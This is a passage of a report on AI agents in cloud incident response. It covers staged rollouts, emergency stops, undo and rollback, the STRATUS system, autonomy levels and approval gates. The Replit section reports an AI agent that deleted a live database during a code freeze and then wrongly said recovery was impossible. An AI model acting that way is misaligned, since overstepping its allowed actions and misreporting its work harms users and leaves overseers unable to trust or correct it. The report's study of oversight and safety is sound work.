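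The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The main change went out gradually. During that rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the change, and they switched the tool off through the global configuration system. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the engineers followed a standard procedure for a kill switch, a control that quickly disables a faulty rule. The procedure had worked before, but nobody had used it on this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

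The change reached the entire network within one minute, and monitoring raised the alarm three minutes after the change. Fast detection shortened the outage but did not reduce the number of customers affected.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced that configuration would go through the same stages as software. Each team has to define what counts as success, how quickly a change may spread and what to do if it fails. If a step goes wrong, the system reverses the change automatically. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had finished Snapstone, a tool that applies this process to configuration. Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last working configuration if it can't read a new one. The company has also split the system that runs customers' programs into separate copies for different groups, and updates the copy for non-paying customers first. Even with gradual release, that system went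 through more than 50 deployments in one week.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. That seems plausible for the specific faults, but it is the company's own assessment, and Cloudflare says only that "in most cases" changes no longer spread instantly. The reforms also carried risks. The cleanup task that deleted customers' addresses in February 2026 was part of the reforms and was meant to replace a risky manual process. Staged release didn't yet cover the address system when the task went live.

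### When to skip the stages

Gradual release conflicts with urgent repair, because customers who are waiting for their stage still have a broken service. A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let *f* be the share of requests that already fail, *d* the extra minutes that staging takes, *q* the chance that the repair turns the incident into a total outage, and *t* the minutes such an outage would last. If a canary would catch the bad repair, staging is better when

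q × (1 − f) × t > f × d

Suppose staging takes 15 minutes and a total outage would last 30 minutes. With 30% of requests failing, staging is better if the repair has more than about a 21% chance of causing a total outage. With 5% failing, the threshold drops to under 3%. With 90% failing, staging isn't worth the delay at any level of risk, because a total outage would add few further failures.

The formula covers only lost requests, so a repair that could delete or corrupt data needs caution even in a total outage. The formula also requires an estimate of *q*, which few companies have. Benchmark results like those of Qi and colleagues don't provide one, because an invalid repair may be useless rather than harmful.

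In December, Cloudflare used gradual release for the urgent change and instant release for switching off a testing tool it didn't need at the time. The company now says that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary". The main argument for keeping the option is that a new defence is of little use if it arrives after the attack. Even in an emergency, though, there may be time for a brief test. In November, Cloudflare's engineers confirmed that the old file restored service, then released it to the whole network six minutes later.

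Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect ordinary canary releases and waiting times to become bottlenecks as AI increases the number of changes. They want automatic tests that measure a system's health faster and adjust the pace of each release. Such tests can shorten the analysis, but a slow memory leak will still take just as long to appear.

### Emergency stops

When an agent is doing damage, engineers need to be able to stop it before they know the cause. The "Red Button" in Google's control service lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval. With the last option, agents can still investigate and propose repairs.

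In Cloudflare's February outage, engineers declared an incident at 18:18 but took until 18:46 to identify and stop the cleanup task that was deleting address blocks. At 22 deletions a minute, those 28 minutes account for more than half of the lost blocks. A button that stops all automated changes would have let the engineers stop the deletions before finding the task, as long as it covered ordinary scripts as well as AI agents.

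Stopping an action halfway can leave the system in a bad state. If the shop's engineers pause the move when 60% of traffic has reached the standby, the standby will keep receiving 6,000 requests a second and stay overloaded until they send traffic back. If the stop button blocks that change too, it will prolong the outage, so it should block agents but not the engineers who take over.

The stop also has to work when much of the company's software is down. In both 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems locked employees out of tools they needed. AWS couldn't update its public status page for the first two hours of the S3 outage because the page's controls depended on S3. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it on 7 April 2026. The stop also needs testing in the conditions where it would be used. The December outage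 began when engineers used a familiar kill switch on a kind of rule they had never used it on before. Companies that use agents could add the stop to their drills and press it while an agent is moving traffic in a test system.

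## When can a wrong action be undone?

A damage limit gives engineers time, but they still have to reverse the wrong action. They can often restore a system's settings, but they can't undo everything that happened while the settings were wrong. If the shop moves too much traffic to its standby, one command sends it back to the main region, but that doesn't bring back the customers who gave up and bought elsewhere.

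### From traffic rules to sent e-mails

| Action at the shop | What engineers can get back | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Moving traffic to the standby | The old traffic rule, within seconds | Payments that failed in the meantime |
| Restarting the payment service | A running service | The contents of its memory, which would have shown the leak |
| Changing the structure of the orders database | The old structure, if someone prepared the reverse step | Some of the data saved in the new form |
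| Deleting order records | Everything in the last backup | Orders placed since that backup |
| E-mailing customers that their payment failed | Nothing | Customers who have read it may already have paid again |

A restart destroys evidence, though it looks like the most harmless action in the table. A copy of the payment service's memory, taken beforehand, would show which data the leaking release never discards. Zhao and colleagues point out that each operational action changes the evidence available for later decisions. The shop could take one slow server out of service, keep it running for study and restart the others.

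Changing a database's structure, or schema, can make a later rollback unsafe. Suppose the shop's new release splits the "name" column into a first and a last name. If engineers roll back the code but not the database, the old release will look for a column that no longer exists. Neon, a database company that sells snapshots for this situation, warns that rolling back only the code can lead to broken queries and mismatched data. The schema change would therefore rule out the shop's simplest remedy for the memory leak, which is to roll back the code alone.

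*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) cites a scheme that grades every agent action as idempotent (repeating it changes nothing further), reversible, compensable or irreversible. An action is compensable if another action can offset its effect, as a refund offsets a charge. The grade depends on the setup as well as the action. Deleting records is largely reversible if a tested backup exists, and an e-mail held in an outbox for ten minutes can be cancelled during that time. The computer scientists Brown and Patterson, in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, call drawing the line between recoverable and non-recoverable changes "non-trivial". The speed of recovery matters too, as the 13 hours without Cost Explorer showed.

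### Rollback, backup and compensation

Rollback works best for settings. Kubernetes stores a description of how each program should run and keeps adjusting the live system to match it, so an engineer can roll back by restoring the old description. A database is harder to roll back because customers keep adding to it. If someone deletes an online shop's orders at 10:00 and engineers restore the backup from 2:00, they lose the eight hours of orders placed since then.

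Brown and Patterson (*Undo for Operators*, 2003) built an e-mail system that lets an operator undo a mistake without losing the work users have done since. The operator rewinds all stored data to a point before the mistake and repairs the problem. The system then replays everything users have done since that point. It can do this because it records users' requests, such as "deliver this message", not just the results. If a badly configured spam filter threw away good mail, the replay sends the same mail through the corrected filter.

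A replay can contradict what people have already seen. A message that someone read yesterday may disappear under the corrected filter, so the system leaves an explanation in the mailbox. The system also delays effects that it couldn't take back. When it can't deliver a message, it immediately sends the sender a provisional notice but typically holds the final one for four hours. If operators fix the fault in that time, the message still arrives. The shop could likewise hold an agent's e-mails to customers until the incident is over. But replaying orders would charge every card again unless the system recognised the charges that had already gone through.

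Compensation means counteracting an action whose effects can't be erased. Database researchers developed it for long tasks called sagas, which they split into small steps, each with a matching reverse step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. RAC logs every tool call. When a step fails, it retries if the error looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the reverse steps, starting with those for actions that depend on others. For example, if an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, RAC cancels both bookings. On complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to more than 8 times as efficient, in both time and text processed, as recovery planned by a language model.

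When RAC finds no reverse step for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This matters in incident response because a tool that permanently deletes logs also has no reverse step. It would be safer to ask a person before using a tool with no known reverse step.

Agents are much worse at recovering from a fault than at doing the original task. *UndoBench* (2026) ran 12 tasks in 2,880 pairs, each with one normal run and one run with an injected fault. Agents passed 83.5% of the normal runs but recovered in only 39.0% of the faulty ones. Even when they had passed the normal run in a pair, they recovered in only 46.7% of the faulty runs.

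A change can succeed even though its confirmation never arrives. An agent that assumes the change failed may repeat it and charge a customer twice. The remedy is to check the current state before retrying or undoing anything. In a small scripted test on two of the benchmark's tasks, this check prevented an unnecessary repeat in all 40 simulated cases.

### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the leading AI conference NeurIPS, describes a research system that repairs cloud services without human approval and makes undo part of every repair. One of the system's agents detects failures and another diagnoses them, both with read-only access. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes those that fail.

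The system's safety rule, Transactional No-Regression, requires that a completed repair leave the service no worse than before. STRATUS measures this with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service levels + w₃ × unhealthy machines

STRATUS groups up to 20 commands into a transaction. It records the system's state and severity at the start, runs the commands and measures the severity again, treating a complete outage as infinitely severe. If the severity is the same or lower, it keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes them all.

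Suppose every weight is 1 and the shop starts with two alerts, one violated service level and no unhealthy machines, so the severity is 3. The agent moves all traffic to the standby, whose servers begin to crash. There are now five alerts, two violated service levels and 12 unhealthy machines. The severity has risen to 19, so STRATUS sends the traffic back.

To make actions reversible, STRATUS keeps a stack of records, each with a command, the object it changed and that object's earlier state. The undo agent reverses the latest change first. STRATUS is supposed to block any action that has no reverse step, such as deleting a whole section of a Kubernetes system. It makes some other actions reversible, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

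Every finished transaction either leaves the severity no higher than it was at the start or returns the system to its starting state. By induction, a series of finished transactions can't leave the severity higher than it was when the incident began. In one of the paper's examples, a software upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the upgrade stays. In another, a faulty version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and undo returns it to 15.

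This guarantee covers only the states between transactions. Chen and colleagues call the states within a transaction "hidden" because the other agents don't see them, but customers still experience a severity of 30 before the undo. The formula also counts a trivial alert the same as a serious one and has no term for lost data. A repair only has to leave the severity no higher than before, so changes that achieve nothing can stay in place and accumulate.

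#### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench. The table shows the share it solved with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| System | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS, repeated attempts without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

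On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of problems STRATUS solved from three to nine. Without it, each new attempt started from the state the last failed repair had left. On ITBench, undo made no difference. STRATUS fixed eight of the ITBench problems by restarting the affected programs, because the injected faults didn't survive a restart. Chen and colleagues concede that restarting may not fix real faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

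The evidence that undo helps agents find a repair therefore comes from 13 problems. Undo didn't make up for a weak model, since STRATUS solved only three of the 13 with either of two other models. Retrying also took time, and STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab repair problem, compared with less than four for the best earlier agent. These success rates also don't measure how often a failed attempt left the service worse, which the safety rule is meant to prevent. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, cites benchmark results for STRATUS but none from production.

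#### What happens without each assumption

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undo restores the earlier state exactly, and every transaction has a limited length.

STRATUS uses a lock to let only one of its agents make changes at a time, but the lock doesn't apply to the shop's engineers. Suppose STRATUS records the payment service's settings and tries a higher memory limit, and meanwhile an engineer rolls back the leaking release. Kubernetes keeps the memory limit and the release in the same object, so if STRATUS then undoes its change by restoring that object, it also brings back the leak. Or the engineer's repair might lower the severity enough for STRATUS to keep a harmful change of its own.

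*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) states that aborting one agent's work must not undo another's. It proposes attaching a task's identifier to everything the task changes, in every system, so that software can reverse only those changes. This is still a research proposal, and people and older scripts would also have to use the identifiers.

The guarantee fails if undo is incomplete. If a repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 and a partial undo lowers it only to 22, the system is still worse off than before the repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo isn't practical for every change, especially one that involves data inside applications or contact with outside systems, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

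Undoing a change exactly may not return an outage to its earlier severity, because a service also changes by itself. For example, if the payment service's memory is filling up and an agent spends 15 minutes on a useless change to checkout, the memory keeps filling during that time. Undoing the change restores the shop's old settings, but the outage is now worse.

The guarantee applies only once a transaction ends. Without a limit on length, an agent could keep making the service worse without breaking the guarantee, because it would never reach the comparison that triggers the undo. The limit of 20 commands prevents an endless series, but one slow command could still keep customers waiting for an hour, so a company would also need a time limit.

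### How to tell that a repair has failed

Before it declares success, STRATUS checks that the alert has cleared, that user requests succeed and that the system's components are healthy. In one test, a service was running the wrong program, and 115 of 117 test requests failed even though every component looked healthy. STRATUS kept investigating and corrected the program, after which none of 120 requests failed.

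A postcondition is a fact that must hold after an action for the action to count as a success. For the shop, suitable postconditions would be that 99.9% of payments succeed and that no backlog remains. The shop should roll back an action only if the service is worse than before it. If a repair halves the number of failed payments but still misses the 99.9% target, the shop should keep it and continue working, because undoing it would double the failures.

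Some repairs make the service worse before they make it better. In the STRATUS example, the successful upgrade raised the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, so a rule that triggered a rollback after any increase would have stopped it partway through. The shop could roll back immediately if the service crosses a hard limit, such as a doubling of failed payments, and otherwise give the repair perhaps ten minutes to work. Engineers should choose both limits before the action runs, when nobody is yet invested in its success.

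The waiting period also has to suit the fault. A fixed wait, like the one Google's AI Operator uses, can miss a slow failure. Suppose the shop restarts the payment service, and memory use climbs from 30% to 44% in the next ten minutes. Payments are fast and the alert is quiet, but memory is filling by 1.4 percentage points a minute. It will be full in another

(100 − 44) / 1.4 = 40 minutes

This repair would pass a ten-minute check for errors but fail a check on the memory trend. Restarting the service or triggering the fault again, as Incident-Arena does, gives a faster answer, but few companies would want to do that to live payments.

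### When rolling back is the wrong repair

A rollback is itself a change to a live system, and it can make an incident worse.

#### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. AI played no part, but the case shows that a standard rollback can spread a fault. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

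Knight's order router ran on eight servers. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The 2012 update was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched it on. A technician failed to copy the update to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

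When the first orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven correct servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which then started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem". In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

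The old code had seemed safe the day before only because no orders with the flag had arrived. A rollback restores an earlier version of the software but doesn't change the requests it receives. The SEC doesn't state how much of the loss came after the rollback. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that. Knight also had no way to reverse the trades, which left it with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions.

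Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. An AI system that collects evidence from many sources might have noticed them, though it could still have recommended the same rollback.

#### Replit, July 2025

An agent can also give wrong advice about whether recovery is possible. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

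According to a post by Lemkin reproduced by LatestLY, the agent then told him that a rollback was "impossible" and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback did work. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts the data came back.

It isn't clear why the agent was wrong. Lemkin suspected that it had either made up the answer or didn't know the options. Replit's documentation could also mislead an agent. The Stack quoted a passage stating that a rollback includes "any database changes". In another version of the documentation, rollbacks leave the database unchanged by default, and restoring a live database requires a separate procedure. An agent that read only one version could wrongly promise a full recovery or wrongly rule one out.

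Believing that recovery is impossible can make a loss permanent. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit, typically keeps a history of changes for up to seven days. A user who gives up, or spends a week re-entering records by hand, may miss that window. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. To test such a claim, a company can have its engineers check the backup system directly for restore points and try one on a copy.

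NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said backups with one-click restore already existed. The company also began separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. Separation would help even when an agent is wrong about whether data can be recovered, because a mistake during development could no longer delete live data.

#### Rolling back past other changes

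The more often a company releases software, the more changes a rollback can remove. If dozens of changes have gone live since the last version known to work, returning to that version also removes any bug fixes and security patches among them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem".

Suppose 2% of changes are fixes that a service can't safely lose. The chance that a rollback past *n* changes removes at least one of them is

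1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is 18% for ten changes and 55% for 40. Google expects AI to multiply the amount of new code by about four, so a rollback over the same period could become considerably riskier even if the quality of each change stays the same.

Google proposes two alternatives. Engineers can build feature flags into the software, which let them switch off one faulty part within moments and leave the rest running. Or an AI system can write and release a small patch for the fault, an approach engineers call fixing forward.

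Flags are the faster option, but someone must have added the right one in advance. They also need upkeep. Knight's disaster involved a reused flag and a function that nobody had removed in nine years, and a kill switch set off Cloudflare's outage in December 2025. A company that relies on flags should regularly test each flag in both positions and delete code it no longer uses.

Fixing forward keeps the intervening changes but relies on new code written during an outage instead of a known version. Google's paper gives no figures on how often such patches work. Agents often choose invalid or incomplete repairs, so a patch needs at least the same tests and gradual release as any other change, and these take time.

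If the shop's leaking release also fixed a bug that charged customers twice, rolling it back would stop the slow payments but bring back the double charges. If the leaking part had a feature flag, engineers could switch off only that part. Otherwise, they could save a copy of the memory and restart the servers in turn every half hour, before the memory fills, until a patch has passed its tests.

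## How much should an AI system be allowed to do without approval?

The shop's agent could take many actions, from restarting one server to moving all the traffic. Checks, damage limits and undo make these actions safer, but the shop still has to decide which ones the agent may take without approval. There is little published evidence on whether autonomous repairs help, and the gains Google has measured come from AI systems that assist engineers.

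### Google's five levels

Google splits incident work into five functions and defines each autonomy level by which of those functions the software performs. The table follows the scheme of Papapanagiotou and colleagues.

| Level | Watches the service | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Plans further steps and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Human | Human | Human | Human |
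| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Software | Human | Software | Human |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Human |
| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Google grants L3 only for specific, well-defined situations, so the same agent can be at L3 for restarting a server but L2 for moving traffic. An L4 agent would also handle incidents that no simple runbook covers. It would try a repair, watch the result, then try another or roll back until the service was stable.

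The requirements for promotion get stricter at each level. L1 mostly requires that the investigation tools exist and that engineers use them. For L2, Google needs confidence that the agent proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out. Google considers the step to L3 critical because at that level nobody checks the agent's decisions as it makes them. The agent has to show sustained, statistically significant success on incidents for which human experts have verified the right repair. For L4, the agent also has to manage complex incidents from beginning to end.

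Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and fixed rules grade the final action. The action counts as correct only if it matches the verified repair exactly, including details such as the program and its version. At the shop, "roll back the payment service to version 41" could pass, but "roll back the recent release" would fail. This strictness makes sense because an autonomous agent has to specify an action that software can carry out, with no engineer to fill in missing details.

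Exact matching can also reject a different repair that would have worked, or reward the agent for copying an engineer's mediocre choice. The test also has the usual limits of replaying past incidents.

Google doesn't publish the success rate it requires, but the calculation used for canaries shows how much testing a strict requirement would take. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent makes mistakes less than 1% of the time takes about 300 representative incidents without a mistake. Collecting them would take ten months for a fault that occurs daily and 25 years for one that occurs monthly, so an agent can hardly qualify this way to act without approval in rare and severe incidents.

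Google's agent, AI Operator, currently works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. It has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many it acted on alone or how often those actions were right.

### Where Google's gains come from

In Google's A/B tests, showing engineers a suggested cause cut time to mitigate by 10%. Google reports a larger gain, about 44%, from its investigation dashboards. When an alert fires, these dashboards collect the relevant measurements, similar past incidents and runbook passages on one page. They also run automatic checks from a library of more than a hundred that product teams have written for their own services.

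The 44% applies only to "supported incidents", which are presumably those that the checks cover. Like the incidents behind Microsoft's figure for runbooks, these may be familiar faults that are quicker to fix anyway. The paper describes a controlled comparison for the 10% figure but not for the 44%.

Both gains come from tools that assist engineers rather than from an agent acting alone. Engineers decide whether to start a repair, which they can do from a dashboard. Google has published no comparable figure for AI Operator, so outsiders can't tell whether autonomous action saves more time than good advice.

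### What researchers have tested

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for each system by the most demanding setting in which someone tested it.

| Grade | Setting | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design without a test | That the idea is feasible on paper |
| E1 | A benchmark, including injected faults | Which system is more accurate on those problems |
| E2 | Replay of past production incidents | Accuracy on realistic incidents, with the benefit of hindsight |
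| E3 | A user study or deployment | That people use the system |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether the system speeds recovery, and what harm it does |

A grade applies only to the part that was tested. If a company runs a data collector in production but tests the AI diagnosis on old records, the diagnosis gets E2. By this standard, Google's nightly tests are E2 evidence, however strict the scoring.

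Only two of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited can change a service, and neither has E4 evidence. Twelve of the 22 have some E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation. Researchers tested none of the 22 with a human approving actions before the system takes them, although AWS and Microsoft both sell agents that work this way. The audit doesn't include those agents or Google's AI Operator, so it is a better guide to what researchers have shown than to what companies run.

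One of the two is STRATUS, the system that undoes failed repairs, which has only benchmark results. The other is Nissist, a Microsoft system (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It breaks runbooks into small steps and links each possible result of a step to the step that should follow. If software exists to carry out a step, Nissist runs it, reads the result and continues. Otherwise it hands the step to an engineer.

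Twenty on-call engineers tried to resolve five incidents, some with Nissist and some by hand. Nissist needed no human help in 77% of the simple cases and 53% of the hard ones. It cut the time to mitigate by 99% in simple cases and 95% in hard ones. A 99% cut would turn an hour into less than 40 seconds, faster than many real repairs take effect, so the study probably measured how quickly people got through the instructions. An and colleagues don't report how often Nissist took a wrong action or what damage one would have done, and five incidents would be too few to measure that.

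### Narya, an exception without a language model

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found comes from an older and much narrower system. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which Microsoft built for its Azure cloud. Azure's customers rent virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer. When Narya detects signs that a physical computer will soon fail, such as disk errors, it can keep new customers off the computer, move the existing ones elsewhere while their programs run, restart the underlying software, send the computer for repair, or do nothing.

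Narya learns which action works best by randomly assigning different actions to computers at risk of failure and counting how often customers' virtual machines are interrupted over the following weeks. It had been in production for 15 months when the paper was published. In nine experiments, it reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the fixed plan that engineers had tuned for years. Using the best of the tested actions from the start would have reduced them by 35%.

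Even an inaccurate system can be safe to run without approval if its mistakes do little harm. About a fifth of Narya's predictions were false alarms, but Microsoft could tolerate this because most of the actions disrupted customers very little. Moving a running virtual machine usually causes only a brief pause, and Narya limits how many computers it takes out of use at once.

The experiments also contradicted some of the engineers' expectations. One kind of restart had done well in offline tests, but it failed on all 51 computers where Narya tried it in production. For another fault, doing nothing looked best until late March 2020, when moving customers away became the better choice. Levy and colleagues aren't sure what changed. A decision to let an agent act without approval may therefore stop being justified within a few months, even if nobody has changed the agent.

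Microsoft later built a larger system based on Narya. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports that this system, in operation since 2024, has further reduced reboots by more than 36%.

Few agents could be tested as thoroughly as Narya. Azure has a vast number of similar computers, so Narya can assign actions to them at random and compare the results, and interruptions are easy to count. The shop has one payment service and perhaps a few serious incidents a year, which is too few for this kind of test.

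### A claim of no critical incidents

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports far more autonomy. Malik, who works on Azure's networks, describes a group of agents that diagnose and repair network faults at "a major cloud provider". One agent plans the repair, another carries it out, and a third checks the result and undoes the repair if the result is bad. The paper lists "zero critical incidents" among its results but omits most of the information needed to judge them.

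| Reported result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Agents resolved more than 90% of incidents alone | How many incidents there were; the figure covers only well-understood faults |
| Repairs were about 100 times faster than by people | Whether the people had equally easy incidents |
| Fewer than 5% of repairs were needless | How often agents applied the wrong repair to a real fault |
| Rollbacks followed a "small percentage" of attempts | The percentage |
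| No critical incidents | What counts as critical, how many actions the agents took, and in which months |

The absence of critical incidents is hard to interpret without the number of actions. By the same calculation as before, no critical incidents in 300 actions would be compatible with a true rate of one in 100, while none in 300,000 would be strong evidence of safety. There is also no comparison group, and engineers might have had no critical incidents in those months either.

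Malik explains the zero by saying the safety framework kept all potentially harmful actions from reaching production "without appropriate verification". That describes whether the checks ran, but harm can still occur when they do, as the S3 and Facebook outages showed. The paper also reports that no needless repair had an impact visible to customers, which is closer to what a company wants to know, but it gives no count for this either.

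The paper's rules for promoting an agent are more specific than its results. To move up a level, an agent has to meet thresholds for successful repairs, speed, needless actions, rollbacks and human overrides over a minimum period. If it fails too often on one kind of incident, it automatically drops to a lower level for that kind. If failures rise across all kinds of incident, the whole system goes back to only giving advice.

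Autonomy levels from different publications aren't comparable. At level 2, Google's agent acts after approval, an agent in the scheme by Zhao and colleagues can only read, and Malik's agent acts alone, with people reviewing its work afterwards. A customer who hears that a product has "level 2 autonomy" needs to ask whose levels the seller is using.

### Three positions

#### Read access only

The incident response consultant Beth Adele Long wants AI systems to have only read access during incidents. In the discussion that Salter edited, Long considers an exception for trivial, low-risk cases but drops it because write access "powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous". Long adds that incidents are confusing enough without responders having to unwind "a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed".

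Google's figures support this position more than its plans do. If advice alone can shorten incidents by 10% to 44%, a company can benefit substantially without letting an agent change the service. Engineers also know that any change they find came from a person or ordinary automation, which makes the system's state easier to explain.

The Kiro team at Amazon works much like this. Its agent completes about 250 investigations in a typical month without supervision. The median investigation takes 13.6 minutes, and 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. Somarouthu explains that the team limits the agent through permissions. Each unattended session gets read-only credentials by default, and a request for administrator rights returns an error.

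The remaining calls include posts on tickets and requests for help from other teams. These don't change the service, but they still need limits. Ten agents investigating the same incident could send another team ten identical requests, so they share a record that limits them to one.

Somarouthu writes that there is "no single autonomy setting" and that every action needs its own rule. In one week, the engineers told the agent to stop asking permission to draft code changes, since a person reviews each draft. They also told it never to resolve a ticket or change its severity. The agent increasingly drafts repairs too, which a human has to review. Somarouthu doesn't report how often the agent's diagnoses are right or whether incidents have become shorter.

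Limiting an AI system to read access doesn't prevent failures like the one at Amazon's store, where an engineer acted on bad advice. It also delays repairs until an engineer is awake and has read the diagnosis, even if the service only needs a restart.

#### Autonomy for narrow, reversible actions

Google, like Zhao and colleagues, would let an agent perform that restart. Google wants to keep the cost of operations steady as AI multiplies the amount of new code, so it plans to automate predictable repairs, such as those for local capacity shortages and known temporary failures. Engineers could then concentrate on unfamiliar problems. Repeatedly asking a person to approve the same safe restart causes delay, and the habituation studies suggest that it adds little scrutiny.

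Zhao and colleagues expect greater autonomy to consist of many narrow permissions rather than one agent that may do anything. They recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. The agent first works on past incidents, then investigates live alerts without being able to change anything, and then acts with approval. It should act alone only after repeated success in limited production trials.

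They also want promotion to be reversible. A company should track how often engineers overrule the agent, how often its changes have to be rolled back, and how many incidents fall outside its permitted range. If unsupported actions become more common, or the telemetry changes, the agent loses write access and goes back to investigating. The Narya experiments support this rule.

A permission for a single action can still be too broad if it doesn't limit how often the agent can repeat that action. Suppose the shop lets its agent restart payment servers whenever payments are slow. The memory leak looks like a minor incident at first, and each restart clears the alert. The agent could keep restarting servers for days without exceeding its permission, while the leaking release stays in place and nobody hears about the problem. The shop could prevent this by calling an engineer after the second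 restart in a day.

#### Wider autonomy, because delay also harms users

One argument for letting an AI system do more without approval is that waiting can do harm. Malik writes that network failures can spread within seconds, while people take minutes to hours to investigate and repair them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues likewise call any delay in mitigation costly. If customers can't pay, each minute spent waiting for approval is certain to do harm, while a wrong action is only a possibility. A fair comparison should also account for the fact that the engineer on call may be half asleep and may approve whatever the agent proposes.

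Staffing is another argument for letting AI systems act without approval. Venkat Ramakrishnan, president of NeuBird AI, which sells an incident response agent, says that infrastructure keeps growing while the teams that run it stay the same size or shrink. According to *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), the company's new product puts its agent in charge of the response and calls in people when human judgement is needed. Ramakrishnan claims that such an agent could cut the time one large company needs to install a security patch from a week to seconds. This is a sales claim without published measurements, and the patches still go through the customer's own approvals and gates.

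AWS proposes to replace some human review with mathematical proof. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users feel constant human review defeats the purpose of automation. AWS's Greenlight service, announced on 1 December 2026, lets a company define rules for its agents and then proves that the agents can't break them. A proof covers every possible case, which no amount of testing can do.

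But a proof that an agent obeys a rule doesn't show that the rule is right. The shop's agent could overload the standby while obeying a rule that permits moving traffic there.

The argument from speed is also weaker for language-model agents than it first seems. Google's system takes about two minutes just to gather evidence, so a failure that spreads within seconds requires simpler automation that follows fixed rules, such as servers that reject excess requests. An agent is still faster than an engineer who needs 5 minutes to respond and an hour to find the cause, but the value of that speed depends on how often the agent is right and how much damage its mistakes do.

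### When a gate is worth the delay

An invented example shows how these quantities interact. An engineer working alone resolves an incident in 60 minutes. An agent acts after 10 minutes, and if the action is right, the incident ends there. If it is wrong, it adds 120 minutes to the outage, and then the engineer needs the usual 60, for a total of 190. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, the average incident lasts

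0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 190 = 46 minutes

Now the company adds a gate, which could be an automatic check, a human approval or both. It takes 5 minutes and stops 70% of the wrong actions, but it also stops 10% of the right ones. Incidents with a stopped action go to the engineer and last 10 + 5 + 60 = 75 minutes. A right action that passes ends the incident at 15 minutes, and a wrong one that passes leads to 195. The average is now

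0.8 × (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 75) + 0.2 × (0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 195) = 39 minutes

The table repeats the calculation for a more accurate agent and for actions that can do ten times as much harm.

| Agent's accuracy | Minutes added by a wrong action | Average without the gate | Average with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 46 | 39 |
| 95% | 120 | 19 | 25.5 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 262 | 104 |
| 95% | 1,200 | 73 | 42 |

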